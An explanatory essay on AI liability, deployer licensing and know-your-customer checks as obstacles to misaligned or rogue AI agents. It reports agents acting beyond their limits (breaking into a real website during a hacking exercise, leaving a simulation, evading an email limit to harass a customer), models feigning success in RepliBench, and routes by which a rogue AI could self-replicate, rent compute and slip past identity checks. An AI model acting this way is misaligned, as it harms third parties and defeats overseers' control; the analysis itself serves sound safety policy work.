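Session logs could help clear an innocent user, but the provider that holds them is often also the AI's developer, which has an interest in blaming the customer. If a government required providers to record customers' names but didn't give customers access to the logs, it would make users easier to find without helping them defend themselves.

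Operators don't always take the blame when a machine causes harm. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Elish thinks two things protected the technicians. They could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had spent months establishing that the manufacturer was at fault by the time the press took up the story. Know-your-customer rules make a verified name available on the first day, when investigators know least about the cause.

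A more direct answer is to make the developer liable. Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Arbel and colleagues cite as a thoughtful way of allocating risk to developers. Weil would have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. He would also allow punitive damages when a modest harm shows that the developer risked a far larger one. He argues that nobody could collect compensation after a catastrophe, so developers must pay for the risk beforehand. This is the problem of limited assets on a larger scale, since even the richest developer could not cover the damages.

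Developer liability makes user checks less important, because a victim who knows which model acted already knows whom to sue. But if the developer paid for everything, the owner who went on holiday would have no financial reason to set a limit next time, even though setting one would have cost her nothing. To encourage both to take care, the law has to divide damages according to what each could have prevented. User checks then remain useful because a developer that pays the victim first needs to know who the deployer was to recover her share.

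### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places duties on deployers, but mainly on those who use "high-risk" systems, in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, these deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. They must also suspend use of the system if it presents a risk, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). These duties are sensible, and they apply whether or not the deployer intended harm.

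The AI Act's duties for deployers, set out in Article 26, do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in effect since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices to August 2, 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same new dates. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 26 is in the third section. Even after the duties take effect, a garden furniture shop's sales agent would probably not count as high-risk. Regulators impose the Act's penalties on companies, so a victim who wants compensation has to rely on other law,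 although a court might treat a breach of Article 26 as evidence of carelessness.

Since December 2, 2026, a new part of the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Cooley explains that a deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. A provider can break it without that purpose, by selling a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. For this harm, the EU holds the provider, which can change the system, responsible for unintended results.

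The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does something similar for compensation. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The developer of a model can count as a manufacturer, and so can the software firm that builds a sales agent on it. A deployer normally does not count as one unless she substantially modifies the product.

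Two of the directive's rules are relevant to the scapegoat problem. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is also not reduced when someone else's carelessness contributed to the harm. But only natural persons can claim, and only for listed kinds of damage, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of private property or data. The harassed customer might qualify if the messages made him ill. To recover business he lost because of the forum posts, he would instead have to sue the shop owner or the developer under national rules on negligence or defamation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

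Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Some AI developers had tried that defence, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that labour unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

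The section does not impose strict liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. If the former customer sued in California, neither the shop owner nor the developer could use the defense that the agent acted on its own. The blameless owner could still show that she had set a limit of two emails and had no reason to expect the agent to evade it, and could point to the developer's share of the fault. She would need the session log to make either argument well.

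## Licences that require competence, supervision and insurance

A licence could have required the shop owner to arrange to keep her own copy of the session log before she switched the agent on, which an identity check can't do. The licence requirements that seem relevant to misaligned AI are training, limits on what the agent can reach, a person who can halt it, and insurance or assets to cover the harm. Nobody seems to have argued in print for this combination as a defence against misaligned AI, so the case for it is a reconstruction.

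A licence that requires competence, supervision and insurance could prevent more harm than a passport check, possibly without turning anyone away. The hypothetical provider has a million accounts and 100 harmful incidents a year. 5% of its account owners are careless, and their agents do harm ten times as often as everyone else's. If a licence made these owners as careful as the rest, about 69 incidents a year would remain, compared with 99.5 after the passport check.

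The saving depends entirely on the tenfold difference in incident rates between careful and careless owners. If the AI fails in ways that a careful owner can neither see nor prevent, both groups suffer incidents at the same rate, and making everyone careful would not reduce incidents. Some of the four licence conditions work better against such an AI than others.

### Training

A course could teach the owner to set firm limits, test the agent on invented customers and recognise trouble in its log. It would help less if the owner approved every plan without reading it.

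Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seem to have drifted towards this habit when it asked their permission at each turn. Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of its requests. The high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, since most requests may have been harmless, but users also paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

Suppose an untrained owner reads one plan in five and recognises 30% of the harmful plans she reads, so she catches 6% of all harmful plans. A course that doubles her skill raises this to 12%. If software also handled the routine plans, giving her time to read half of the rest, she would catch 30% of the harmful plans that the software left for her to review. A licence that required the course but did nothing about her workload would lose much of this benefit.

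Training does not help a supervisor catch a misaligned agent when its misbehaviour leaves no visible sign. An agent that writes a hospital's prescribing software could leave a weakness in the code that experienced engineers would miss, and a ward manager with a certificate in AI supervision would be even less likely to find it.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

The blameless owner's limit of two emails was only an instruction. A licence could instead require the shop's email system to enforce the limit. The system would count the messages and block a third, and the agent would have no password that let it change the count. This works even if nobody notices that the agent is misbehaving.

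The barriers that contain an AI agent still have to be built properly. Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, reported in July 2026 that a set-up mistake had left OpenAI models connected to the internet during a hacking exercise. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the name of an invented target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. A licence could require someone to test the barrier from the inside before the agent starts work.

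Some jobs require dangerous access. An agent that manages prescriptions has to be able to change them, so blocking such changes would defeat its purpose. An agent can also do harm without exceeding its limits, since two emails are enough to threaten someone.

### A person who can halt it

On July 25, the UK's AI Security Institute began a test in which AI agents attacked simulated networks and could use the live internet to find tools. Agents running on models from OpenAI and another company took actions outside the simulation. The institute thinks this may have happened partly because it had not told the agents how they could use their internet access. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI.

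A licence that requires only a named person and an off switch would shorten the hour it took to stop the agent. To shorten the three days it took to notice the problem, the licence would also have to require alarms and somebody awake to answer them. A furniture shop can't employ a night shift, but it could run the agent only during opening hours.

The licence could also include a drill in which the owner stops everything, including emails the agent has already scheduled and any second model it can switch to. Many owners would probably find they had missed something. But even a well-practised owner can't stop harm that takes only a few seconds or that the agent hides.

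### Insurance or assets to cover the harm

Compulsory insurance could make the $2,000 software worth buying for the owner with only $100,000 to lose. Without insurance, the software would save her just $300 a year. Suppose a leak of customers' card details would cause $1,000,000 of losses, and she would have a 60% chance of having to pay for them. An insurer covering the full amount would expect to pay out $6,000 a year if she didn't have the software and $3,000 if she did. If the insurer passed on the difference, buying the software would cut her premium by $3,000, which is more than the software costs.

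The insurer has to check that she uses the software. If it charges every shop the same price and covers the whole loss, she saves nothing by being careful, not even the $300. A licence could instead require her to hold $1,000,000 of her own, but few shop owners could do so.

Insurance still helps somewhat when nobody can predict the AI's failures. It compensates victims, and an insurer with thousands of customers may notice that agents built on one model leak more often than others. The insurer can then charge more to cover that model, which would lead some owners to stop using it.

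Insurers would have to worry about faults that many customers share. In this example, 10,000 shops paying $6,000 each would bring in $60 million, enough to pay the 60 claims expected in an average year. If a faulty model update made 1,000 agents leak in the same week, the insurer would expect to owe $600 million. It would probably cap its payments to avoid this, and the victims would bear the remaining losses.

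### What driving licences suggest

Researchers have measured the effects of licensing on young drivers, who generally mean well. Under graduated licensing, a teenager first drives with a fully licensed adult, then alone with limits on driving in risky conditions, such as at night, and finally without restrictions.

*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared quarterly counts of drivers in fatal crashes across American states from 1996 to 2007, using drivers aged 30 to 59 to control for influences unrelated to the licensing laws. Laws rated good were associated with a 30% lower fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds than laws rated poor.

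Reviews of many studies mostly agree that the laws help:

- Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, concluded that graduated licensing reduces crashes, though by varying amounts. In five studies of injury crashes, Russell and colleagues found a median fall of 21%, with results ranging from 2% to 46%.
- *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and put the fall in crashes at 19%, but rated the quality of the evidence low.
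- *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* notes that the reviews it covers relied on observational studies, and that an early one found no reduction.

Licensing programmes for young drivers may delay some fatal crashes rather than prevent them. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* describes a study that linked the programmes to 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds, who were free of the restrictions.

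The evidence for driving lessons is weaker. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* describes a review of nine studies that found no compelling evidence that high-school driving courses reduced crashes. The courses were even associated with more crashes among young drivers, because they led teenagers to get their licences earlier. If AI agents are at all similar, a certificate of competence might encourage owners to give their agents more power sooner. Under a graduated licence, an agent would at first only draft emails, then send them to twenty customers a day, and later to the whole customer list.

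The comparison with driving licences has serious limits. A driver controls the car from moment to moment, whereas the shop owner gives her agent a goal in the morning and may not check on it until the evening. Novice drivers also improve with practice, but an owner's practice may do little to correct a fault in the AI. The developer can replace the model overnight, so six good months may be weak evidence about the one she has now. Unlike a car, a model that understood it was on probation might behave well only until the restrictions ended.

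### Approval programmes for hacking work

The closest existing schemes for AI come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' models normally refuse much hacking work, but security professionals need to do some of it to find weaknesses before criminals do, so the companies relax the restrictions for approved customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers of access, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two.

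| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants show | Examples of security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a description of their security work | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of skill, such as certifications or past test reports | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic |
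| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also that they may test critical systems such as power grids, and why the tier below is not enough | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended work and, if asked, their security capabilities | Hardware security keys for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A need for advanced, authorised security work, which OpenAI approves separately | Single sign-on; for the GPT-6 Cyber model, API access only from approved internet addresses by default |

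Most of these conditions concern the applicant's purpose and skill, or keep thieves out of the account. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it aims to reduce misuse and does not expect the checks to prevent all of it. Anthropic also asks in-house and government hacking teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

A few conditions could also restrain a misaligned agent. Controls on outgoing traffic might stop it from reaching a third party's website. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it could use the same data to detect an agent acting against its user's wishes.

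OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment. From September, OpenAI required individual customers to use hardware security keys, which protect against account theft. But it only encouraged customers to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and listed sandboxing and monitoring as best practices.

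OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* goes further by telling a team to name the person who runs its first task and the person who reviews it, and to keep people involved in high-impact findings and fixes. Anthropic similarly requires security firms that use Claude in a service for their own customers to have their staff review the finished work before a customer receives it. That review would catch a bad report, but not necessarily harmful actions the agent took while preparing it.

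Approval also makes supervision more important, because the customer gets a model with fewer restraints. In OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

Neither programme's published conditions mention insurance. OpenAI's participation terms, as of August 2026, make a business customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. If a third party brings a claim over a use that breaks the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. An innocent firm whose agent attacked the wrong company could owe those costs and, if it had few assets, be unable to pay them.

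### Users, deployers and developers

A user licence depends on testing the person, as a driving licence does. It suits ordinary work, where carelessness causes much of the trouble and the possible harm is limited.

A licence for deployers in high-stakes work would cover a specific deployment, such as one hospital's use of a particular agent with set permissions and a person on call. An inspector could test the access controls and watch a shutdown drill, and would have to return when the hospital changed its model. The EU's postponed duties for deployers of high-risk systems include some of the same precautions.

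A licence for developers would require evidence about the model itself, which users can't easily produce. OpenAI, for example, ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an improvement of that size carried over fully to customers' accounts, the invented provider would have 50 incidents a year instead of 100, whereas perfect licensing of the owners would leave 69. Fixing the model would also protect customers whose agents fail in ways they can't see.

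Arbel and colleagues suggest that the law will eventually need to grant and refuse licences to AIs themselves.

### The case against licensing

Licensing gives power to whoever issues the licences. Anthropic considers each applicant's legal environment and who the work is ultimately for, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every highest-tier application with the US government. These precautions are reasonable for a company distributing hacking tools, but if every AI agent needed a similar licence, a few companies would decide which businesses could use agents. Defenders of licensing could answer that a public authority should decide instead, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

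Small users may struggle to qualify. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers to get Red Team Access, so a person working alone can't meet that condition. Fixed costs would be a similar problem for small shops. If training, logging and inspection cost $3,000 a year, an agent that earned a shop owner $4,000 a year would hardly be worth having, while a chain could spread the expense over hundreds of branches.

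The companies have tried to reduce the problem for defenders. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days. OpenAI has committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. These measures would not help a furniture shop, and a general licensing scheme would need much lighter conditions for agents that can do little damage.

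A licence can also make people trust an agent too much. Irregular and the AI Security Institute had expertise and legitimate aims, and their agents still acted outside the limits set for them. The incidents show that a customer could satisfy conditions about purpose and skill and still lose control, but they can't be used to estimate how often licensed deployers would have trouble, because both organisations were running tests with unusual settings. A licensing authority could limit false confidence by publishing incident rates for licensed and unlicensed deployers, so that researchers could test the scheme as they have tested driving laws.

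In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly to restricting access to AI. They class licences to build or distribute powerful AI as "nonproliferation", alongside bans on open-weight models. They argue that such rules are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and malicious people will ignore the law. They also argue that limiting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

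For the harassed customer, resilience might mean an email service that blocks a sender after the third unwanted message and a forum that removes abuse quickly. These measures work whether the owner, the agent or a thief is responsible, and they also work against agents running on open-weight models.

Supporters of licensing can accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise rules about who may build or distribute models, whereas a deployer's licence would leave models on sale and regulate what people connect them to. Locks, alarms and insurance are ways to contain harm or recover from it, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour giving AI systems only the access they need. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to make such measures compulsory, and for whom.

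A good email filter may well be enough for the furniture shop. Recovery is less adequate in a hospital, because it comes too late for a patient who has received a fatal dose. A health inspector could require the hospital to prevent any AI agent from doubling a dose without a pharmacist's approval, whichever model it used.

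## Identity checks as an obstacle to the AI itself

Licence conditions require somebody to hold the licence. Suppose the owner of the garden furniture shop closes the program and cancels the bank card, but the agent has already copied itself to a server that it rented under an invented name. The agent then has no deployer who could be trained, insured or contacted. Because it opened the server account itself, it is the server company's customer.

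The friction view fails when the AI itself is the applicant. The view assumes that facts about the applicant predict little about harm that comes from the AI, but here the identity check applies to the source of the harm.

In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 applications, 50 of them from AIs acting on their own. Its identity check passes 99.5% of the people and 20% of the AIs. The fraction in Bayes' rule that was close to 1 for innocent users is here 0.2 divided by 0.995, or about 0.2. The check keeps out 40 of the 50 AIs, while refusing the same number of applicants at random would probably keep out none.

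A provider could learn more from a careless owner's intended use than from her passport, but a passport check is more useful against a rogue AI. The AI can write a convincing description of its intended use in a second, but it has no passport or face to show.

An identity check at sign-up obstructs only an AI that needs a new account and can't take over an existing one. The shop's agent did all its harassing from the owner's accounts and never had to apply for one. A model that misbehaves inside its developer's systems doesn't need an account either. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked partly from an account that a stranger had opened.

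### What an AI needs when nobody sponsors it

An AI operating on its own needs computing power, money to pay for it, and accounts to get both. A cloud company, a bank and a model provider may each ask who is applying. How much the AI needs depends on what it has copied.

The AI may have copied its weights. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte. A common type of rented machine has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so an AI of that size would need at least two. Once it had them, it wouldn't need an account with any AI company.

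The AI may instead have copied only its instructions and memory. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, points out that an agent running on OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, consists of a few text files of about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model runs on a provider's computers. Even with a long history, the files might come to one megabyte. A slow home connection can upload that in about a second, but would need about nine days to upload the terabyte of weights.

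The agent that copies text therefore has a much easier start, and some hosting companies offer free servers that are good enough for it. But it can't act without a model, so it depends on somebody's account with a model provider for as long as it runs.

### RepliBench and the identity check that every model failed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested many of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025). The paper identifies four abilities an AI would need to spread across the internet by itself: getting money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for long periods. AISI wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and ran AI agents through them in a sealed environment with imitation versions of outside services.

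The tasks test the parts of self-replication separately. If an AI can't do one of the parts, it probably can't replicate by itself, provided the researchers have identified the right parts. Even if it can do all of them, it might still fail to put them together.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is generous, because an agent with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of solving the task.

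One task required the agent to present an invented person's identity to a simple imitation of a KYC system. Every model failed completely, according to AISI's *RepliBench* page. The same models were good at navigating the websites of computing providers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

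These results are out of date. AISI predicted at the time that scores on the identity task would improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests. It published newer RepliBench results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those it tested in the spring of 2025. The case for identity checks today therefore can't rest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure.

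The original scores may also have understated what the models could do. Some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported success without doing anything. But the imitation check was simple, and a model that could beat it might not get past a provider that compares a live face with a document and looks up the document's number in an official register.

Counting ten attempts as one is reasonable for this task, since a refused applicant can try elsewhere. If each provider catches a rogue AI 95% of the time, and the AI applies to 20 providers whose decisions are independent, its chance of getting at least one account is

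1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If providers warn one another after a refusal, so that the AI gets only three attempts before all of them are on alert, its chance of getting in falls to 14%. Raising the rate at which each check stops the AI from 95% to 97% would help much less, because an AI with 20 attempts would still get in 46% of the time.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If one provider rejects a false identity, others may reject it for the same reason, which would make repeated attempts less useful. But many providers buy their checks from the same few companies, so an AI that found a weakness in one of those services could use it repeatedly.

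### Whether checks can keep a rogue AI short of computing power

In 2024 the evaluator METR analysed what it called rogue replication. The analysis found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents obtaining computing power, though its authors disagreed about the threat.

Identity checks might not be decisive against a misaligned AI. Many capable chips are outside the big cloud companies' data centres, many of them in gaming computers. Some firms that rent out machines ask few questions, and if every firm in one country became strict, a firm in another might serve the customers they turned away. An AI with money could also pay people to act for it. If it split itself into many groups that knew little about one another, the police might find it as hard to eliminate as a network of criminal hackers.

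An AI wouldn't need to be superhuman to do any of this, but doing it wouldn't necessarily make the AI powerful. A rogue AI with a few hundred chips would be competing with AI companies that have hundreds of thousands. If those companies kept improving their models, the rogue AI would soon be out of date, and people would have better AI systems to help look for it. Growth would also make it easier to find, since every additional machine would mean another payment and another landlord who might ask questions.

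People may agree that a few rogue copies could survive for a long time but disagree about how much that would matter. One worry is that governments might someday agree to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous. The companies would then stop pulling ahead, and a rogue AI that ignored the agreement would have time to catch up. A more optimistic answer is that governments able to enforce such a slowdown could probably also restrict the supply of chips to rogue AIs.

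An identity check can be useful even if this dispute is unresolved. If a check limits a rogue AI to 20 machines instead of 2,000, the AI still operates, but it can do less work, run fewer copies and earn less money to fund its expansion. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the world's computing power requires an identity check, and there seem to be no public figures for that.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

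*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents made of text files are less dangerous than models that escape with their weights, but will probably arrive sooner. The essay compares them to computer viruses, which don't threaten civilisation but cause a great deal of expense and trouble. The likely harms are scams, spam and the use of other people's computing resources.

An AI agent can copy itself to a rented server without facing an identity check if its user already has an account there. Suppose a user, Alice, tells her agent to do this. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login details to create the server, installs the free software, copies its own files across and starts the new agent. This case is harmless, but it becomes worrying if Alice stops paying attention or a copy starts opening its own accounts.

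Several kinds of company could then intervene:

- The hosting company can switch off the server. This works well on an ordinary host, once somebody has noticed the agent. It is harder if the agent runs on a network of computers that no single company controls.
- The model provider can refuse to serve the agent. The agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.
- A payment company can block its card. Cutting off cryptocurrency is more difficult.

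For now, the model provider is in the best position to stop an AI agent because, according to the essay, only the most sophisticated models can keep an agent going for long. The provider can close an account on its own computers without having to find a server in another country, and every copy that depends on the account immediately loses access to the model. Nobody can do this to an AI that has its own weights and its own machines. The provider's advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve.

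Closing accounts isn't enough if the agent can open new ones just as quickly, and this is where an identity check helps. Suppose that each copy applies for five accounts a week, that a share *s* of the applications succeeds, and that each new account supports one new copy. Providers find and close a share *c* of all the accounts every week. The number of copies then changes each week by a factor of

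(1 + 5*s*) × (1 − *c*).

If a weak check accepts 20% of applications and providers close 30% of accounts each week, the weekly growth factor is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and a hundred copies become about 2,900 in ten weeks. With a stronger check that accepts 2%, the factor is 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, and the hundred copies shrink to about seven. Providers close the same share of accounts in both cases, but the stronger check keeps the agents from replacing their losses fast enough.

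Real agents' success rate would not stay fixed. According to the essay, copies will differ slightly and the ones best at spreading will spread most, so the whole population may get better at it. If one copy learned how to get past a check, it could share the method in a text file. The success rate might then jump from 2% to 20% in a week, which is a reason to act while there are few copies.

One verified account could also support many copies of the AI, and the check would then slow its spread much less. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person helps only if the provider also notices when a single account is running five hundred agents, and the provider can monitor for that without knowing the customer's identity.

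The essay recommends that hosting companies learn to recognise servers that constantly call on AI models, that model providers learn to recognise the agents themselves, and that financial companies consider when to demand stricter KYC from agents. It acknowledges that many agents will be doing legitimate work for a responsible person and may look much the same from outside as rogue ones. An identity check might help distinguish them, because a legitimate agent has somebody who can vouch for it. Asking for that person only after an account looks suspicious would spare other customers the check.

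### Checking the customers of computing providers

An AI that has a copy of its own weights can avoid model providers, so any identity check would have to come from whoever rents it chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the United States require such checks. They are concerned mainly with foreign militaries and with companies that train dangerous models, but in a footnote they consider an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want providers to make sure customers are legitimate legal entities, partly to stop "rogue AI systems from taking unauthorized actions".

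Under their scheme, the provider would collect a company's registration papers, address, directors and tax number. It would also identify the "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or substantially control the company, and record their dates of birth, home addresses and government ID numbers. The customer would describe in general terms what the computing power was for. The provider would check the information against official registers, keep records, and watch for use that didn't match the description.

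The government would define high-risk profiles, and the provider would report customers who fit them. Most of the example profiles concern sanctions lists and links to countries of concern. An ambitious rogue AI could fit two others quite well, because its source of funds might be unclear and it might want far more computing power than leading models normally require.

The question of who controls a company seems the most useful one for stopping an AI. A company registered in Delaware can have genuine papers and still take all its instructions from an AI. To pass the check, someone would have to falsely claim to be in charge of it. The answer may become harder to interpret if countries allow companies without human shareholders, as Argentina's government has proposed, because the AI managing such a company really would control a legitimate legal entity.

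Banks' experience suggests that it is hard to get a truthful answer to the question. Egan and Heim note that shell companies have made it difficult for the US Treasury to enforce its rules. They also say that banks largely ignored a duty to report transactions until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

The main obstacle to using the scheme against a rogue AI is its threshold. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount of computing used to train a model such as GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. They set the threshold high so that the rules would affect only a handful of large customers who could afford the paperwork. They also leave out the computing needed to run trained models, though they mention that governments might want to oversee it later.

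A rogue AI would first run itself. If the two machines holding its weights cost $40 an hour together, it would spend about $350,000 a year and take more than 140 years to reach the $50 million threshold. Chips perform more operations per dollar now than in 2023, so it would reach a threshold measured in operations sooner, but probably still after decades. The scheme would catch the AI only if it tried to train a successor on the scale of the leading companies.

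A misaligned AI might still avoid being caught if it split the work among several providers. Egan and Heim expect customers to try this, just as bank customers began dividing their money into smaller amounts when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000. They want each provider to check whether several accounts belong to one customer, and they want providers to share information about customers who spread their orders around. American competition law may restrict such sharing, so they ask the government for guidance on what it allows.

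Renting out chips has one advantage over selling them that doesn't depend on the threshold. A provider that discovers a rogue AI among its customers can switch it off, whereas a seller can't recall a chip. The provider can do this without knowing what the customer is computing, since billing records already show how many chips are in use and for how long. It does need a reason to be suspicious, and a customer with no real person behind it may give one the first time the provider asks for a video call.

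### What became of the American proposal

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), they would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment method, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

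In some ways the proposal suited the problem of a rogue AI better than Egan and Heim's scheme did. Its identity checks applied to accounts of any size, including free trials, which would appeal to an AI without money. It required providers to plan for customers whose identity they could not confirm, including when to refuse them, restrict them or close their accounts. A separate part covered foreign customers training large AI models, and its definition of models that could pose a serious risk included those able to evade human control through deception.

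But the proposal exempted an account from all its other requirements if the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". The provider had to use reasonable diligence to verify this, so an AI could not qualify merely by claiming to be American. It could, however, have rented any amount of computing power through a real American acting on its behalf.

The proposal seems to have stalled. The department took comments until the end of April 2024. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American computers but argued that flaws in the proposed rules would make them ineffective. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. As of May 2026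 the department still hadn't issued a final rule, according to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. VOVE ID sells identity checks and would like such a rule, which makes its admission more believable.

An American rule from January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licences to export certain chips to China. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. This duty to check users applies only to chips that need this kind of licence.

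### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American export controls restricted where advanced chips could go but placed few limits on who could use them remotely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

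The new rule, in effect since November 19, aims to close that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

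"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by spreading customers across buildings.

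Operators can hardly comply without finding out where their customers are headquartered and who owns them. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider how the rule affects their customer due diligence. Some may ask every large customer for company records, and those checks could incidentally expose a front company set up by an AI. But an operator that follows the rule will be looking for a Chinese parent company, and might find a front company with no parent reassuring.

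| Scheme | Whom the provider or supplier has to look for | Size at which it applies | A rogue AI on two machines, rented through an American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Any large customer, and the people who control it | About the computing used to train GPT-4 | Far too small |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers and foreign owners | None for identity checks | Exempt once the provider has verified the American |
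| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Companies based in China, Macau and other listed countries, or owned from there | More than 12,000,000 units, or about 760 H100 chips | About 2% of the threshold, and the wrong nationality |

Nobody designed these measures mainly to stop an AI from renting computers for itself. According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It would be a coincidence if it also caught a rogue AI, and it almost certainly won't catch one making small rentals.

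Unlike the existing rules, one designed to obstruct a misaligned AI would apply whatever nationality the customer claimed, and it would start at about the size of machine that can run a capable model. It would require a live person to accept responsibility for the account, and to do so again from time to time. This rule is a reconstruction, though it combines elements that Egan and Heim and the Commerce Department had already proposed. It would also cover many researchers and small companies that fall below the existing thresholds.

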